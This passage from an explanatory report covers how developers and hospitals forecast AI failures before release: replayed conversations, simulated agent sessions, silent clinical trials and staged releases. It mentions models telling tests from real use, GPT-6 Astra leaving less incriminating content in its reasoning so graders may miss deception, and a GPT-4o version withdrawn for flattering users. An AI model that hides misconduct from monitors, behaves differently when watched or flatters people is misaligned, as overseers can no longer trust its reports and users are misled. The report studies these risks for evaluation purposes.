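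The simulation did less well against the simple assumption that GPT-5.4 would behave like the model before it. It scored better for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but no better on the overall measure the researchers had chosen in advance. Its advantage was clearer for the behaviours that changed most, which are the ones a developer most needs to be warned about. For these, it had the smaller error in eight of 11 cases.

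All five forecasts that missed by more than a factor of two were too low. Even with real conversations, the test could make the model look better behaved than it was in use, although the five errors may share a single cause because they came from the same software.

The researchers looked for that cause by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations to GPT-5.4. The model and the users' messages were the same, so any difference from its real behaviour had to come from the test setup. They calculate that with a perfect setup, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. They have since fixed a difference between the test software and the live product's software, but only forecasts for later models can show how much that helps.

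The forecasts were also partly made after release. The researchers registered a first set before GPT-5.4 came out, then improved the simulation and revised the forecasts after release, before looking at the results. They corrected further errors after seeing them. On the corrected figures, the simulation gave better forecasts than the difficult prompts for six of nine behaviours, but the researchers do not treat this as confirmation.

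The clearest success has been in making tests hard for models to distinguish from real use. GPT-5.2 classified 5.12% of simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.38% of real ones. It classified 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from ordinary test suites as tests, largely because of obvious clues such as exam-style questions. A model that misbehaves only when it classifies a situation as real would probably misbehave in such a simulation too.

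### What a replay leaves out

A replay uses conversations that people had with an older model. If a new model can do more, people will ask it for things that the old conversations do not contain. The study also left out business customers and conversations with attached files, and it tested only one reply at a time. OpenAI states that its experiments could not measure behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, so developers still need separate methods for rarer failures.

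Agents are harder to replay because their actions depend on files and websites that keep changing. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm the test is supposed to prevent. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second model simulate the tools' responses, and tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees.

At first, a judge based on GPT-5.4 mistook the simulated session for the real one only 11.6% of the time. That rate rose to 49.5%, close to chance, after the researchers gave the simulator the original session, the code as it had stood at the time, a store of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. But the simulator was also GPT-5.4, and a newer model might detect signs of simulation that this judge missed.

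The method also depends on graders that can detect misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reports that Astra is less likely to put incriminating information in its written reasoning. The graders in the earlier study relied on that reasoning to detect deception. If the graders in this simulation did too, part of the drop in flags could come from misbehaviour they missed.

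Outsiders do not have OpenAI's conversations, but they can make rough predictions without the developer's permission by using WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Predictions based on 100,000 WildChat conversations were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for predictions based on recent private ones. The WildChat predictions also correctly identified which of two models would do better about 64% of the time.

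### Silent trials in hospitals

In a silent trial, a system receives live data and its answers go into a log that the people doing the work cannot see. Researchers later compare the answers with what happened. This tests the system on real cases without letting its mistakes harm anyone.

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a silent trial at a children's hospital in Toronto. The model used ultrasound images to predict which infants with swollen kidneys would need surgery. It scored 0.90 on past images, on the same 0.5-to-1 scale used for the hospital sepsis model. From August to December 2020, the researchers ran it silently on 523 kidneys, and it scored 0.50, no better than guessing. At the threshold they had chosen, it marked every kidney as needing surgery.

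The researchers first suspected that the score was low because the new patients were younger and differed in which kidney was affected, but correcting for this barely helped. The main cause was that the old images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. Saving the new images as JPEGs raised the score to 0.85. Because the researchers had found this fix using the same images they tested it on, they retrained the model and ran a second silent trial on 711 other kidneys, where it scored 0.91. Doctors saw none of the model's wrong predictions because both trials were silent.

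Such a complete collapse is probably unusual. *DEPLOYR*, which describes software for running models on live hospital records, reports a silent trial of 12 models that predict laboratory results. The models generally scored several percentage points lower in the trial than on past records. One likely reason is that some information in a finished record is not yet available when the model has to answer. *DEPLOYR* recommends basing the final decision to deploy on the silent trial's results.

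Language models show a similar gap. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests an agent that searches doctors' notes for side effects of cancer drugs. The researchers scored it from 0 to 1, with missed cases and false alarms both lowering the score. It scored 0.92 for current side effects in 263 past notes, but 0.72 in a three-month silent trial with 884 new notes. The trial score also covered the severity of each side effect, whether the drug had caused it and how certain the doctor was. The agent had scored 0.92 or 0.93 on each of these in the past notes, so including them does not explain the drop. The researchers attribute the drop to a wider range of cases and to changes in how doctors wrote their notes.

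Running the agent on all 884 notes cost about $18.50, so such a trial mainly requires time and experts to check the answers. A silent trial at a London children's hospital took six months to cover 1,052 admissions, according to *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*. Even with no failures, that many cases would rule out only failure rates above about 0.3%. A newer model can also come out before a six-month trial ends. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra by mid-November.

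A silent trial cannot show how people respond to the answers, because nobody sees them. Gallifant and colleagues studied this with 17 research staff, who reviewed some notes with the agent's help and some without. With help, the median time per note fell from 428 to 242 seconds, and the share of notes with every current severity grade correct rose from 19.4% to 25.9%. Staff also agreed with one another much more often, but Gallifant and colleagues warn that the staff may have been accepting the agent's suggestions, including its mistakes.

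Silent running suits systems that only give advice, but not agents that book appointments or edit files, because each step an agent takes depends on the result of the one before.

### Releasing to a few users first

In a staged release, a few people use the product first, and the developer offers it to more people only if failures stay below a limit. *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* recommends a silent trial followed by a staged release for laboratory diagnosis. In the first stage of the release, a person approves the agent's actions, the agent has limited privileges, and staff have a tested way to work without it.

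There are few measurements of how well staged releases predict later failures, but OpenAI's figures show what a small release could have found. Williams and colleagues began checking GPT-5.4's real conversations a week after its release and continued for two weeks. At the rate they found, the model's first 10,000 replies would have contained three or four cases of the calculator trick, while their forecast implied 0.17. Three or more cases would occur in about two-thirds of releases of that size at the observed rate, but in fewer than one in a thousand at the forecast rate.

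Releasing a system to a small share of its traffic first still exposes some people to failures. If a service with a million uses a day starts with 1% of its traffic for a week, the limited release covers 70,000 uses. If 10% of those fail, there will be 7,000 failures instead of the 700,000 that a full release would have caused in the same week. This is a reasonable trade-off when the failure is a clumsy answer, but not when it could kill someone or can't be reversed.

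The first stage of a release also has to measure the right thing. In April 2025, OpenAI tried a new version of GPT-4o on a small number of users. They seemed to like it, so OpenAI released it to everyone. Within days, the company began to withdraw it because it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI later acknowledged that some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but that the company had given more weight to the users' response.

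DOT&E now plans to use data from the early, limited use of new military systems. The M85 could have been checked this way in Iraq, three years before the war in Lebanon. A careful search of 20 shell strikes, chosen from the army's firing records, could have shown whether the failure rate was closer to the 0.74% that British commanders assumed or to 5%. Twenty shells hold 980 bomblets, which would leave about seven duds at the lower rate and about 50 at the higher.
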